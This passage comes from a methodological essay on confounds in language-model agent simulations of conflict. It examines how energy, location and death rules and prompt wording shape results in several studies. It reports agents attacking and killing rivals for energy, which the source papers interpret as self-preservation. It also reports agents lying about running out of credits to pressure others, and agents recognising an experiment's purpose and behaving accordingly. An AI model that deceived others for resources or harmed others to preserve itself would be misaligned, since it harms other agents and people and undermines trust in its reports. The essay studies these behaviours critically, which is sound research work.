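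| Energy need brings death at zero energy | Not necessary | An agent may stop at zero and start again when energy arrives. |
| Energy need brings rivalry over a shared source | Not necessary | Each agent may have its own source, or a shared one may yield enough for everyone. |
| Location brings limited reach | Not necessary | An agent may have coordinates and still perceive and affect the whole world. |
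| Having one body rules out copies | Depends on the definition | One program could run in several bodies, but a particular body with its own history could not. |

Needing energy does not by itself make agents rivals, though researchers studying conflict can easily assume that it does. Suppose two agents share a source that yields 10 units a round. If each needs 4 units, both can have enough, but if each needs 6, at least one must go short. The agents need energy in both cases, but they are rivals only when the supply is less than their combined need. A researcher who adds an energy need and a scarce shared source at the same time cannot tell which of them raised conflict.

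The verdict on limited reach applies when location means only having coordinates. The definition of the location factor adds that position limits what an agent can perceive or reach, which makes the link necessary by stipulation. This addition is reasonable, because coordinates that affect nothing would resemble the counter that nothing uses. But someone who wants to know whether limited reach reduces conflict should define location as coordinates alone and treat reach as a separate factor.

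Copies are a harder case because the answer depends on what counts as one agent. If an agent is a program, it can run in two robots at once, even though each robot has only one body. If an agent is a particular body together with its history, a duplicate is a different agent from the start. The definition also affects whether a death counts as permanent. If a robot stops for good and its operators load its saved memory into a new one, the agent has come back under the first definition, but under the second it has died and a similar agent has replaced it. An experimenter has to choose a definition before assigning the run to a cell.

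### When a finding only restates a definition

Redefining a factor can create or remove a necessary link. For example, if "energy need" meant McLeod's existence need, an unmet need would lead to death by definition, so an experimenter who reported that agents with an unmet energy need died would have discovered nothing. Under the definition used for the six factors, the same report would at least describe a rule of the simulation that could have been different.

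In *What is psychologic?*, the psychologist Jan Smedslund calls the empirical study of logically necessary relationships "pseudo-empirical research". *Is psychological science progressing?* (Smedslund, Arnulf and Smedslund, 2022) gives surprise as an example. If "surprise" means the state of having experienced something unexpected, anyone who experiences something unexpected will be surprised, and a survey cannot make this any more certain. The paper also cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's example that a person who can do something and tries to do it will succeed.

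Statistical tests do not prevent this mistake. Geir Smedslund (2008), in *All Bachelors are Unmarried Men (p < 0.05)*, argues that researchers who do not analyse how their concepts are related may mistake a logical implication for an empirical relation. If *d* equals *r* in a simulation, a researcher who recorded 10,000 touches would find the agents co-located every time, and a significance test would give an extremely small p-value. But the result would have been the same however the agents behaved, so it is not evidence about their behaviour.

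Researchers still disagree about how common such research is. *Measuring the menu, not the food* (Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, 2024) reviews studies in which computer programs predicted survey results from the wording of the questions. In one study, a program compared the items of a leadership questionnaire and predicted about 80 to 90% of the pattern in people's answers. It used the English items, although the Norwegian respondents answered in Norwegian.

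Predicting a result from text does not show that the result is true by definition. Arnulf and colleagues give an example in which a program scores the similarity of "The lawn is wet" to "It is raining" at 0.80 and to "The sun is shining" at 0.44. But rain does not make lawns wet by definition, since a lawn under a roof stays dry. Text contains people's knowledge of the world as well as the meanings of their words, so a program that learns from it can pick up both. Likewise, someone might correctly guess that agents short of energy will steal more. The guess would still need testing, because one can coherently describe an agent that is short of energy and never steals.

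Smedslund and colleagues also compare two averages. The models in 1,565 psychology articles explained an average of 42.8% of the variation in outcomes, a figure that barely changed between 1956 and 2022. An analysis of the wording used in 50 of the studies gave an average of about 40%. They conclude that psychologists could have known the findings without collecting data, to the extent that the meanings of words produced those findings. That qualification matters because two averages can be close for unrelated reasons. The example of surprise is more persuasive because readers can check it without any averages.

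A deeper objection is that there may be no clear line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Stam (2020), in *Jan Smedslund and Psychologic*, agrees that much psychological research is pseudo-empirical but doubts that Smedslund can separate it from the rest as sharply as he wants. Stam draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that any attempt to define the line is circular and that scientists test their statements together rather than one at a time. Smedslund answered that what counts as true before any evidence depends on the definitions one chooses. Stam finds this circular too, and adds that agreement about meanings changes over time, as it did with the word "gay".

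The objection matters for claims about everyday words such as "surprise". Smedslund and colleagues themselves report that such words proved difficult to define strictly, and that they came to rely on statements such as "if P is angry, then P is frustrated" without defining either term. The objection matters less for an experimenter who states *d* and *r* in squares. The experimenter claims to know only what follows from those distances, not what everyone means by "contact", and readers who prefer other distances can work out the consequences.

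A definition may settle part of a result and leave the rest open. Conflict includes acts by which one agent blocks another. Suppose a researcher counts a block whenever an agent tries to enter an occupied square. Agents without locations cannot block one another in this way, so giving them locations cannot lower this part of the count, though the size of any rise depends on how the agents move. In an invented example, conflict rises from 4 to 19 per 100 episodes when agents get locations, and 12 of the 19 conflicts are blocked moves. The other kinds of conflict rise from 4 to 7 but could have fallen, so that change is better evidence of how location affects the way agents treat one another.

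## Which links do existing simulators create by their own rules?

Five recent simulations with language-model agents link embodiment factors through rules that their programmers could have written differently. Several report results about attacks, theft or hostility. When a rule links two factors, either could have caused such a result, but a short edit to the rule usually separates them.

### An attack that both kills and feeds

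The agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* live on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent loses 1 unit of energy per step if it stays in place and 2 if it moves, and it gains 50 when it steps onto a food source. An agent that runs out of energy dies and disappears from the grid. Agents can also share energy or attack one another, and an attack kills the victim and gives its energy to the attacker.

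In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Their prompt explained the rules and the available actions but did not tell them to survive. The table gives the percentage of trials with an attack or a gift of energy under this default prompt. (Some models behaved differently when the prompt called the trial a game.)

| Model | Attacked | Shared energy |
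|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The paper does not state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations also fit six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials and each Gemini model in three. If a Gemini model and a Claude model were equally inclined to attack, all three attacks in their twelve combined trials would come from the same model about 18% of the time by chance, so the difference between them is uncertain. The same calculation for GPT-4o's five attacks gives about 1.5%.

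The experimenters interpret the attacks as self-preservation. One agent's written reasoning supports this interpretation, since it describes taking the other's energy as perhaps the only way to survive. But under the rules, a single attack gives the attacker energy, postpones its death and removes a neighbour that might attack first. Any of these could be the motive.

If neither agent moves or sends a message, their 40 units of energy are enough for 40 steps of life in total. Two peaceful agents live for about 20 steps each, whereas an agent that attacks immediately lives for about 40 and its victim dies at once. We therefore cannot attribute GPT-4o's attack rate to energy need alone or to permanent death alone. Testing the attack's two main consequences separately would help distinguish these factors.

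| | Attacker gains energy | Attacker gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Victim dies | The existing rule | Killing without robbery |
| Victim lives | Robbery without killing | Harm of another kind, such as a lost turn |

If GPT-4o stopped attacking once killing brought no energy, hunger would explain its behaviour better than fear of its neighbour. In the robbery condition, a victim that lost all its energy would still starve, so either the robber should take only part of it or the starvation rule has to change too.

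Scarcity is another possible cause, since the two-agent experiment had no version with food. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sometimes attacked in larger runs where food grew back. But those runs had up to 60 agents, lasted 1,000 steps and allowed reproduction, so they differ from the two-agent experiment in too many ways to isolate the effect of scarcity. Repeating the two-agent experiment with a food source beside each agent would be much more informative.

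It is also unclear how far an attack reaches. The system prompt lets an agent attack anyone in its "local view", which the paper describes as an area of five by five squares, or up to two squares away. But an example prompt lists agents and food three squares away, and the reply form requires the number of an "adjacent" agent. The range made no difference at the start of the two-agent trial, where the agents were neighbours. In a larger world, it determines whether an attack resembles a blow or a shot, and so whether the world has physical contact at all. It is also unclear why one agent complained that the other had already attacked it, since attacks are supposed to kill. Answering these questions requires checking the program's code as well as the prompt.

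### What it costs to harm someone

GPT-4o attacked in most of its trials, while the agents in Hansen and colleagues' simulated economy, which has no locations or permanent death, chose sabotage only four times in all. Attacking and sabotage bring an agent very different gains and losses, so location and permanent death may not explain the difference.

| Simulation | Harmful act | Cost to the agent | Gain for the agent | Loss for the victim |
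|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* | Attack | None stated; the agent can still move in the same step | The victim's energy | Its life |
| *TerraLingua* | Taking energy | The action for that step | The amount taken | The same amount |
| Hansen and colleagues | Sabotaging a job | The action for that day and 10 energy | Nothing directly | Any reward for that job |

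An agent that sabotages a job gives up the chance to earn between 200 and 800 energy by answering a question, so even a completely selfish agent would rarely find sabotage worthwhile, with or without a body. Hansen and colleagues make a similar point, and add that agents served themselves in subtler ways. Agents told to maximise their own energy more often recommended that several others attempt the same job, which would force the successful ones to split the reward.

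To compare the two worlds fairly, one could let Hansen and colleagues' agents take energy from one another without giving up the day's job. Both worlds would also have to use the same models, since theirs were small ones that run on local hardware. Scarce jobs might make sabotage more attractive, but Hansen and colleagues tested the two in separate experiments.

### Starvation, old age and removal by vote

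*TerraLingua* starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid and runs for up to 3,000 steps. Each agent begins with 50 units of energy and loses 1 per step. It dies when its energy reaches zero, or after 100 steps no matter how much it eats.

In both grid worlds, an agent that runs out of energy dies permanently, so neither can show the effect of running out of energy separately from the effect of dying. Letting a gift of energy restart a stopped agent would separate the two, but it would also give other agents a new reason to be generous, as it did in Hansen and colleagues' simulation, and that generosity might explain any fall in conflict. An automatic restart after ten steps would change less.

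An experimenter can also keep permanent death and remove the store. *TerraLingua* nearly allows this already. Its prompt template has a switch that removes the rules about energy loss, starvation and food but keeps the limited lifespan. If the rest of the program follows the switch, agents would grow old and die without needing energy. All eight reported conditions keep the food rules and the same lifespan, so they do not show how mortality affects conflict. The switch would still remove energy need and the store together. To separate them, the experimenter would have to give each agent 1 unit of energy every step to replace the 1 it loses.

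The survival-instinct experiments include a way to die that does not depend on energy. Agents had to fetch treasure within 20 steps, and in one version they could reach it only by crossing a deadly poisonous area. GPT-4o complied in every safe trial but in only 33.3% of the dangerous ones. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions. This experiment tests obedience rather than conflict, but a designer could use the same rule to study conflict by putting two agents that need no energy near a patch of poison and letting each push the other into it.

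*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which ten agents spend 15 days in a town with more than 40 places. An agent can die by running out of energy or because the others vote to remove it. A proposal needs 70% approval from the eligible agents at the town hall. This rule links death to co-location because voters must gather in one building. Letting agents vote from anywhere would break the link, and no longer permitting proposals to remove agents would leave energy as the only cause of death.

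### Food with a place

A grid world usually puts food on particular squares, so an agent that needs energy must move, and moving brings it near others. The energy needed to move therefore affects how often agents meet. In the survival-instinct simulation, where moving uses twice as much energy as staying still, GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. In the larger runs, GPT-4o agents also attacked at times, but GPT-4.1 mini agents did not.

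Some of that difference might come from GPT-4o agents meeting more potential victims. That is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 mini also never attacked in the two-agent trial, where the agents started next to each other. Deducting 1 unit at every time step would make moving and staying still use the same amount. *TerraLingua* already does this, although its agents still have to walk to their food.

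Scarcity is hard to isolate for a related reason. *TerraLingua* reports one condition with abundant food, but in that condition food is also spread evenly instead of concentrated in a few areas, and agents see their last 20 steps instead of one. *TerraLingua* acknowledges that this condition changes more than food.

| Condition | Food | Placement | Steps of history | Average length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
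| Core | Scarce | Concentrated | 1 | 1,671 steps |
| Long memory | Scarce | Concentrated | 20 | 755 steps |
| Abundance | Plentiful | Even | 20 | 419 steps |

Groups of agents showed aggression and displays of dominance most often when food was abundant, at 0.33 and 0.367 labelled events after adjusting for group size. A language model assigned these labels from the logs. *TerraLingua* suggests that agents under less pressure to survive defended territory instead of cooperating.

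Aggression was higher with abundant food than in the long-memory condition, even though the amount of history was the same in both. The difference could be due to the amount of food or its placement. Two more conditions would separate these explanations, one with plentiful food in a few areas and one with scarce food everywhere.

Food is not the only influence. When the labels concerned single agents instead of groups, aggression was highest, at 0.12 per agent, in a condition where food was scarce and agents could not read one another's written notes, compared with 0.093 when food was abundant. With only five runs per condition, such small differences are weak evidence about the effect of food or notes.

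The limited range for taking energy also links theft to location. An agent can give or take energy only when another is nearby, and the prompt lists these actions only then. If separating agents reduced theft, the cause might be the lack of opportunity or the lack of a reminder in the prompt. To tell these apart, an experimenter could list both actions at every step and have them fail when nobody is within range. A larger change would let agents take energy from anywhere on the map, so that they still had locations but did not need to be close to steal.

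### Energy without a place

Hansen and colleagues' agents need energy but have no location, and they use energy on language instead of movement. The energy used for each response is 0.015 times the number of tokens times the square root of the model's size, so for 10,000 tokens a model of size 4 uses about 300 units and a model of size 9 uses about 450.

In the table, "competitive" means the instruction to maximise one's own energy, and "cooperative" means the instruction to maximise the group's. The figures are averages over five runs of 30 rounds.

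| | Competitive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds active, largest model (Qwen3.5-9B) | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Rounds active, second largest model (Qwen3-8B) | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Rounds active, a small model (Gemma4-E4B) | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| Actions that the same small model spent on donations | 0% | 29% |
| Collisions per run | 12.8 | 8.6 |

A collision occurs when several agents attempt the same job. It is the closest equivalent in this world to two animals arriving at the same food, but it requires no shared place. Hansen and colleagues point out that agents that are donating or have shut down cannot collide over jobs, so the table does not by itself show that a common goal makes agents better at avoiding collisions. When every model paid the same price per token, no agents shut down or donated, and collisions were about equally common under both goals (19.2 competitive, 20.0 cooperative).

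Deducting energy for tokens also links energy to communication. Each round normally begins with a discussion in which agents recommend actions to one another. When Hansen and colleagues removed this discussion in one experiment, collisions in the competitive condition rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run, which they take as evidence that discussion helps agents coordinate. But removing the discussion also saved energy. The second largest model shut down in one of five runs instead of all five, and the five agents together were active for about 133 rounds per run instead of 109.

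A larger number of active agents would produce more collisions even if discussion had no effect. In the equal-price experiment, agents could still talk, all five stayed active, and collisions reached 19.2. Hansen and colleagues suspect that agents with plenty of energy cared less about avoiding collisions, so that experiment doesn't show whether discussion itself affects collisions. Deducting the energy a discussion normally uses from every agent, even when no discussion takes place, would separate the effect of talking from the effect of losing energy.

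Halving the jobs from 12 to 6 per round raised collisions to 17.2 in the competitive condition, but the three small models still stayed active for all 30 rounds. The experiment made resources scarcer without moving the agents closer together. This would be difficult on a grid, where agents tend to crowd around the remaining food.

### What being in the same place allows

In Akkil and colleagues' town, location determines what agents can do as well as whom they meet. Agents can vote only at the town hall, do research only at the library and file complaints only at the police station. If an experimenter removed the map and made every action available everywhere, conflict might change because agents met differently, because more of them voted or because victims could complain more easily. Keeping the map but allowing votes and complaints from anywhere would isolate the effect of how agents meet.

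Punching has a different problem. Akkil and colleagues group it with actions that the program offers when an agent's recent reasoning suggests they are relevant. An agent that never thinks about violence may never see the option. The number of punches therefore reflects both the opportunity to punch and an existing inclination, so an experimenter cannot treat the opportunity as a separate factor. Offering the action to every agent at every step would fix this.

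The town's rules forbid theft, violence and arson. Akkil and colleagues ran four worlds with a single model each and a fifth with a mix of models, and report one representative run of each.

| Model | Survivors in its own world | Forbidden acts per 100 actions, own world | Forbidden acts per 100 actions, mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
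| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The amount of conflict differed greatly between worlds, even though they all had the same map, energy rules and causes of death. Because these conditions did not vary, the differences do not show what any part of a body contributes. The mixed world had 237 forbidden acts: 158 punches, 55 cases of arson and 24 thefts. Most of the violence therefore brought the attacker no resources directly. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of these acts, so the total is a poor guide to how a typical agent behaved.

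Akkil and colleagues also plot the running total of forbidden acts, but that total depends on how long agents live. The Grok world's total stopped growing when all its agents died within four days, even though they had committed such acts almost as often per action as Gemini's agents. The mixed world's total rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest the behaviour had reached saturation or the agents had developed some restraint. But seven of the ten agents died during the run, which alone could have flattened the curve. Dividing each day's acts by the number of living agents would reduce this problem.

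A count of forbidden acts can also miss conflict that the energy rules encourage. The Claude world had no punches, thefts or arson, but it had 18 confirmed cases of an agent falsely claiming to have run out of credits, typically saying that it would shut down unless others sent it some. The lie works only because running out has consequences. It is debatable whether this counts as robbery, and experimenters should decide that before comparing worlds with and without an energy need.

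### Threats, neighbours and segregation

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 25 agents, split into two arbitrary groups, live in a virtual town for three simulated days. The experimenters vary what the agents believe about danger by repeatedly inserting statements into each agent's perception and memory. These statements assert or deny that the other group poses a "realistic" threat to the agent's safety and resources, or a "symbolic" threat to its values and traditions.

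The experimenters tested the two threats in a full factorial design. In their model of the hourly rate of hostile acts, the coefficients were 0.33 for realistic threat, 0.16 for symbolic threat and −0.15 for the interaction. If the model codes each threat as 0 or 1, realistic threat alone multiplies the rate by about 1.39, symbolic threat alone by about 1.17, and both together by about 1.40, so symbolic threat added almost nothing when realistic threat was present.

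Realistic threat combines fear of injury, which concerns vulnerability to others, with fear of losing resources, which is closer to energy need, so the result doesn't show which fear produced the hostility. Each inserted statement already has separate clauses for the two, so an experimenter could easily state that the other group endangers an agent's safety but not its resources, and then state the reverse. Even then, the experiment would show the effects of a belief, which may differ from the effects of an actual shortage or injury.

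The town also provides some evidence about location. In a second set of runs, Abdurahman and colleagues separated the groups spatially in some towns, and in some towns they made one group four times as large as the other. Segregation reduced hostility in the town as a whole (coefficient −0.95), but hostility became concentrated among majority agents. Estimates for individual agents were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

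Segregation can reduce hostility by leaving agents with fewer targets. It can also increase hostility by limiting friendly contact between the groups. Such contact in one hour went with less hostility in the next (a coefficient of −0.46), and Abdurahman and colleagues report that segregation left fewer opportunities for it. The overall coefficient for segregation combines both effects. Scheduling the same number of meetings between the groups in segregated and mixed towns would show whether living apart itself affects hostility.

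The figure for friendly contact also needs caution. "Contact" here means any kind of interaction, including conversation, rather than touch, and the agents chose it themselves. Agents that were already becoming less hostile might have been more willing to chat, so contact could predict peace without causing it. The threat conditions did not predict how much contact occurred, so threat is unlikely to be a common cause, but differences in personality or daily routine could be. Here too, an experimenter could schedule the meetings instead of leaving them to the agents.

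### Six factors in five simulations

The table classifies the simulations by the six factors. "Unclear" under possible contact means that one agent can harm another, but the description does not specify whether this involves touch. An example prompt from the survival-instinct simulation lists two agents on one square, so co-location is possible there. *TerraLingua* allows only one agent per square, so whether co-location is possible depends on whether agents on neighbouring squares count as co-located.

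The energy and death entries in the row for Abdurahman and colleagues are based on the earlier framework they adapted, which was also a virtual town. *TerraLingua* describes that framework as lacking resource constraints, and says that agents in earlier societies of language models could not die.

Energy need and a depletable store have the same entry in every row. A guaranteed power supply would separate them, but none of these simulations includes one, so comparing the five cannot show which of the two affects conflict. Location and energy need do occur separately, since Hansen and colleagues' agents have only the need and Abdurahman and colleagues' agents have only the location. But these two simulations also differ in their models, prompts and measures of conflict, so a difference between their results could not be attributed to either factor.

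| Simulation | Energy need | Depletable store | Location | Possible co-location | Possible contact | Permanent death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| *TerraLingua* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if neighbouring squares count | Unclear | Yes |
| Hansen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
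| Akkil and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abdurahman and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |

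## What further links arise when language models read about their bodies?

A language-model agent learns about its body from the text of its prompt, and it fills any gaps with whatever usually accompanies such text. An agent told that its energy is limited may act as though running out would kill it, as though the other agents were rivals, or as though it were playing a game, even if the simulator's code makes none of this true. Two factors that a programmer has separated can therefore still change together in the agent's assumptions.

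In an invented example, an energy need by itself adds 4 conflicts per 100 episodes, and conflict would rise by another 20 if every agent believed that death was permanent. Only 10% of agents believe this when the prompt doesn't mention energy, but 60% do when it describes energy as limited. Comparing the two prompts gives a rise of 4 + 20 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 14 conflicts per 100 episodes, 10 of which come from the belief that death is permanent, even though stopped agents can restart in both worlds.

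14 is the right answer for the effect of telling agents that energy is limited, but not for the effect of energy need alone, because most of the rise comes from a belief about death.

### Simulated shoppers

The most detailed study of this problem comes from marketing. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, first circulated in 2023, Gui and Toubia (2025) had GPT-4o mini play a customer in a grocery store. They chose 40 products and varied the price of each from zero to twice its regular price, in steps of 20%. At each of the 11 prices, they asked the model 50 times whether it would buy the product.

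They also asked the model to fill in facts that the prompt left blank. When the current price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date. In a real experiment, changing today's price cannot change what someone paid last month. But in ordinary sales data, a high price often indicates the kind of store and its other prices, and a model trained on such data learns the pattern.

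To see how far this distorted the results, Gui and Toubia asked 1,000 people in the United States similar questions. People bought less as the price rose. The simulated customers bought most at middling prices and less at lower ones, even excluding a price of zero. In a later test, GPT-4o mini's purchase probabilities differed from the human ones by 0.532 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that always answered 0.5 would have done better, since its error could never exceed 0.5. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because each person answered about all 40 products and so had more chance to notice that the prices were arbitrary.

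Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. The prompt could be a question about what a customer does when someone sets the price at $4, or about what customers do in places where the price happens to be $4. These questions have different answers, so no model, however capable, can answer both correctly with the same response. "Your energy is limited" is ambiguous in the same way. It could describe an agent whose energy an experimenter has limited while changing nothing else, or an agent from a world where energy is scarce and death and rivals are also common.

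They tried several remedies, and each had a cost.

| Remedy | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the customer's age, income and similar traits | Purchases came closer to the human pattern | Some distortion remained |
| State a competing brand's price | Customers bought Coca-Cola only at or below that price | The model gave the stated price far too much weight |
| Add psychological traits to 14 demographic ones | Average error fell from 0.225 to 0.097 with one added trait, then rose to 0.193 with 30 traits in all | More detail eventually made the results worse |
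| Tell the model that the price is random | GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397 | The model now predicts a customer instead of playing one |
| Also train the model on human answers | Average error fell to 0.113 | Someone has to collect the answers first |

The errors in the third row come from a different group of people, so they can't be compared with the errors in the rows below. The helpful trait in that row was how readily a person spends money, which is directly related to buying. Gui and Toubia added the traits in only one order, and another order might have produced a different pattern.

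Telling the model about the random price, which the paper calls unblinding, helped every model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, and that change alone might account for some of the gain. An expert prompt that left out the random price would show how much of the gain came from the role.

Not all of these remedies carry over to experiments on conflict. Gui and Toubia wanted to predict people, so they could check each prompt against human answers. Here the subject is the artificial agents, so there are no outside answers to train on or to use in choosing the best prompt. Having an agent play an expert who predicts what agents will do would also replace the behaviour under study with a forecast of it.

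### One sentence about a game

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, one of the conflict experiments, repeated its two-agent trial without food after adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. The added sentence changed no rule and none of the six factors.

| Model | Attacked, default prompt | Attacked, game prompt | Shared energy, default prompt | Shared energy, game prompt |
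|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

(The paper's discussion describes Gemini 2.5 Flash the other way round, as peaceful only under the default prompt. The figures here come from its results table.)

The percentages appear to come from six trials each, which would mean that GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 8% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from three attacks to none, the figure is about 18%. The unchanged result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also weak evidence that the sentence had no effect. Even if the sentence had halved the model's true attack rate from 50% to 25%, six trials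 per prompt would show no fall about a quarter of the time. To have the usual 80% chance of a statistically significant result, an experiment would need about 58 trials per prompt to detect such a halving. These results are a good reason to test the sentence again, but they can't show that the models respond to it differently.

The experimenters take the fall in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that the attacks reflected genuine survival instincts rather than strategic play. This is possible, but the sentence might also suggest that death is not real, that the other agent is a fellow player, or that someone is watching. Each of these could reduce attacks. If the sentence suggested that death is not real, it would in effect have removed permanent death for the agent, even though the code still imposed it.

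The description of one factor can also change how much of another factor an agent has. In the same simulation, single agents received their surroundings either as a list of coordinates or as a map drawn in text characters. They collected two to three times as much energy with the list as with the map. An experimenter who changed the format along with the location factor would therefore also have changed how much energy the agents had.

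### Checking what a prompt implies

The simplest precaution is to state the level of every factor in every cell, including absent factors. A prompt without an energy need might say that agents can act indefinitely without energy, and both prompts might say that an agent that stops will start again after ten steps. In the invented example, if all the agents believed they would start again, the difference would fall from 14 to 4. The experimenter should also look for leftover clues. The example prompt from the survival-instinct simulation reports each agent's age as "steps survived" and lists who has attacked it. Those lines would still suggest danger even without the rules about death.

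Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Intervention* that, with newer models, more detail does not always help. They had models play people of a stated age and sex, showed them one of two opposing statements or had them talk to one of two chatbots, and then asked about traits that neither the statement nor the chatbot could have changed, such as race and citizenship. The answers often differed between conditions, which means the conditions had produced different imaginary people. Adding general facts such as income and education at first made the difference larger for several models in the survey experiment, but facts closely related to the question usually reduced it. Telling a model whether its embodied agent can restart therefore probably helps more than giving the agent a name and a life story.

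Conflict researchers could use the same method to find out what agents assume. Suppose they ask agents whether a stopped agent can ever restart, and get these invented answers:

| Answer | No energy need | Energy need |
|---|---|---|
| It can restart | 30% | 10% |
| It cannot restart | 30% | 70% |
| Don't know | 40% | 20% |

Lin and colleagues measure such a gap by adding up the absolute differences and halving the total, here (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. The measure runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for no overlap. Chance alone keeps it above zero, so it helps to know how large it is between two batches of runs from the same cell. Lin and colleagues put each question to a separate copy of the conversation, so the question can't give the agent ideas during play. However, an agent may invent an answer on the spot without having acted on it before.

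Experimenters should also try several wordings within each cell. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Both copies were told to be strategic players who maximise their payoff. They cooperated 98.2% of the time when this description was plain prose and 23.0% when it was a descriptive list, with 30 runs of each. Changing how the prompt framed the game shifted cooperation by at most 19.3 percentage points. An experimenter who described embodied agents in a list and bodiless ones in prose could therefore mistake a difference in format for a large effect of having a body.

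The same change of format had a much smaller average effect, 27 points, when GPT-5.2 played against fixed strategies. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing a prompt on one agent at a time is therefore not enough. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguished changes to the simulated system from changes to its description, and proposed that a finding be reported as sensitive to the interface if it does not hold when the description changes. The survival-instinct experimenters replaced "attack and kill" with milder phrases and reported similar behaviour, but only in preliminary runs for which they give no figures.

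A further check separates the effects of the code from those of the prompt. This table uses invented numbers to show conflicts per 100 episodes with and without a rule that agents die permanently at zero energy.

| | Prompt does not mention the rule | Prompt describes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code does not enforce it | 5 | 17 |
| Code enforces it | 8 | 20 |

Here the description adds 12 conflicts and enforcement adds only 3, so most of the increase comes from what agents read. The timing of attacks also helps separate the two effects, without any extra cells. In the two-agent trial, neither agent can starve during the first few steps, so an attack in those steps may be a response to the prompt's account of starvation but cannot be a response to an actual starvation. The cell with a description and no enforcement is useful only for a short time, because an agent that reaches zero and carries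 on has evidence that the prompt was false.

### Can a prompt say too much?

Stating every condition explicitly can make the situation artificial. The simulated Coca-Cola buyers responded to a competitor's price that real customers might never have noticed, and an agent told that nobody can die may likewise consider death more than it otherwise would. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how models act in situations structured like strategic games, found that adding explicit numerical payoffs to a realistic story pushed models towards self-interested play. A full list of energy losses and gains might do the same, raising conflict in every cell that includes such a list.

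A complete prompt may also reveal what the experiment is about. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version revised in September 2026, reports an audit of 576 simulation studies. Six recent models, given only the instructions from each study, identified its purpose in 65.2% of cases. The audit names the survival-instinct simulation as easy for models to recognise because it closely follows Sugarscape, a well-known 1990s simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. An agent that recognises Sugarscape may behave as it expects a Sugarscape agent to behave.

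The audit has some evidence that agents act on their knowledge of an experiment, rather than only recognising it when asked. In one study that it repeated, agents saw a list of who was friends or enemies with whom and then updated their own relationships. Some cited a psychological theory in their reasoning, and 60.7% of the groups of three ended in a pattern the theory predicts, compared with 34.4% when agents had to work out the relationships from conversation.

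*The PIMMUR Principles* therefore recommends keeping agents unaware of the design, while Gui and Toubia recommend revealing it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for using language models in psychology, also warns that revealing the design may change the process researchers want to simulate. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to in experiments on embodiment, because an agent can know all the rules of its world without knowing that other agents live under different rules or that anyone is counting attacks. A less familiar world might also make the purpose harder to recognise. At least half of the models recognised the purpose of most studies based on strategic games, but of only about one in eight studies of open-ended agent societies, although there were few studies of the second kind.

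An experimenter can measure the remaining drawback of detailed prompts by comparing agents with and without an energy need twice, once with a short prompt and once with every factor stated. If the energy need raises conflict by 10 in one comparison and by 2 in the other, the short prompt may have let agents assume too much, or the long one may have directed their attention to the rules. Asking the agents what they assumed would help decide between these explanations.

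## Which cells of the full design are impossible, and which are only unusual?

Trying to write a complete prompt for each of the 64 cells shows four reasons a cell can be empty. First, the prompt can contradict itself, as in "You have no position, but another agent may share your position." Second, a clear statement can have no meaning for the agents in the cell, as when "A blow costs its victim 5 units of energy" is applied to agents that cannot touch. The third and fourth reasons apply even to prompts that are easy to write, such as "You can go on acting without energy": a given simulator may have no such setting, and no working robot fits the description.

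| Kind of empty cell | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
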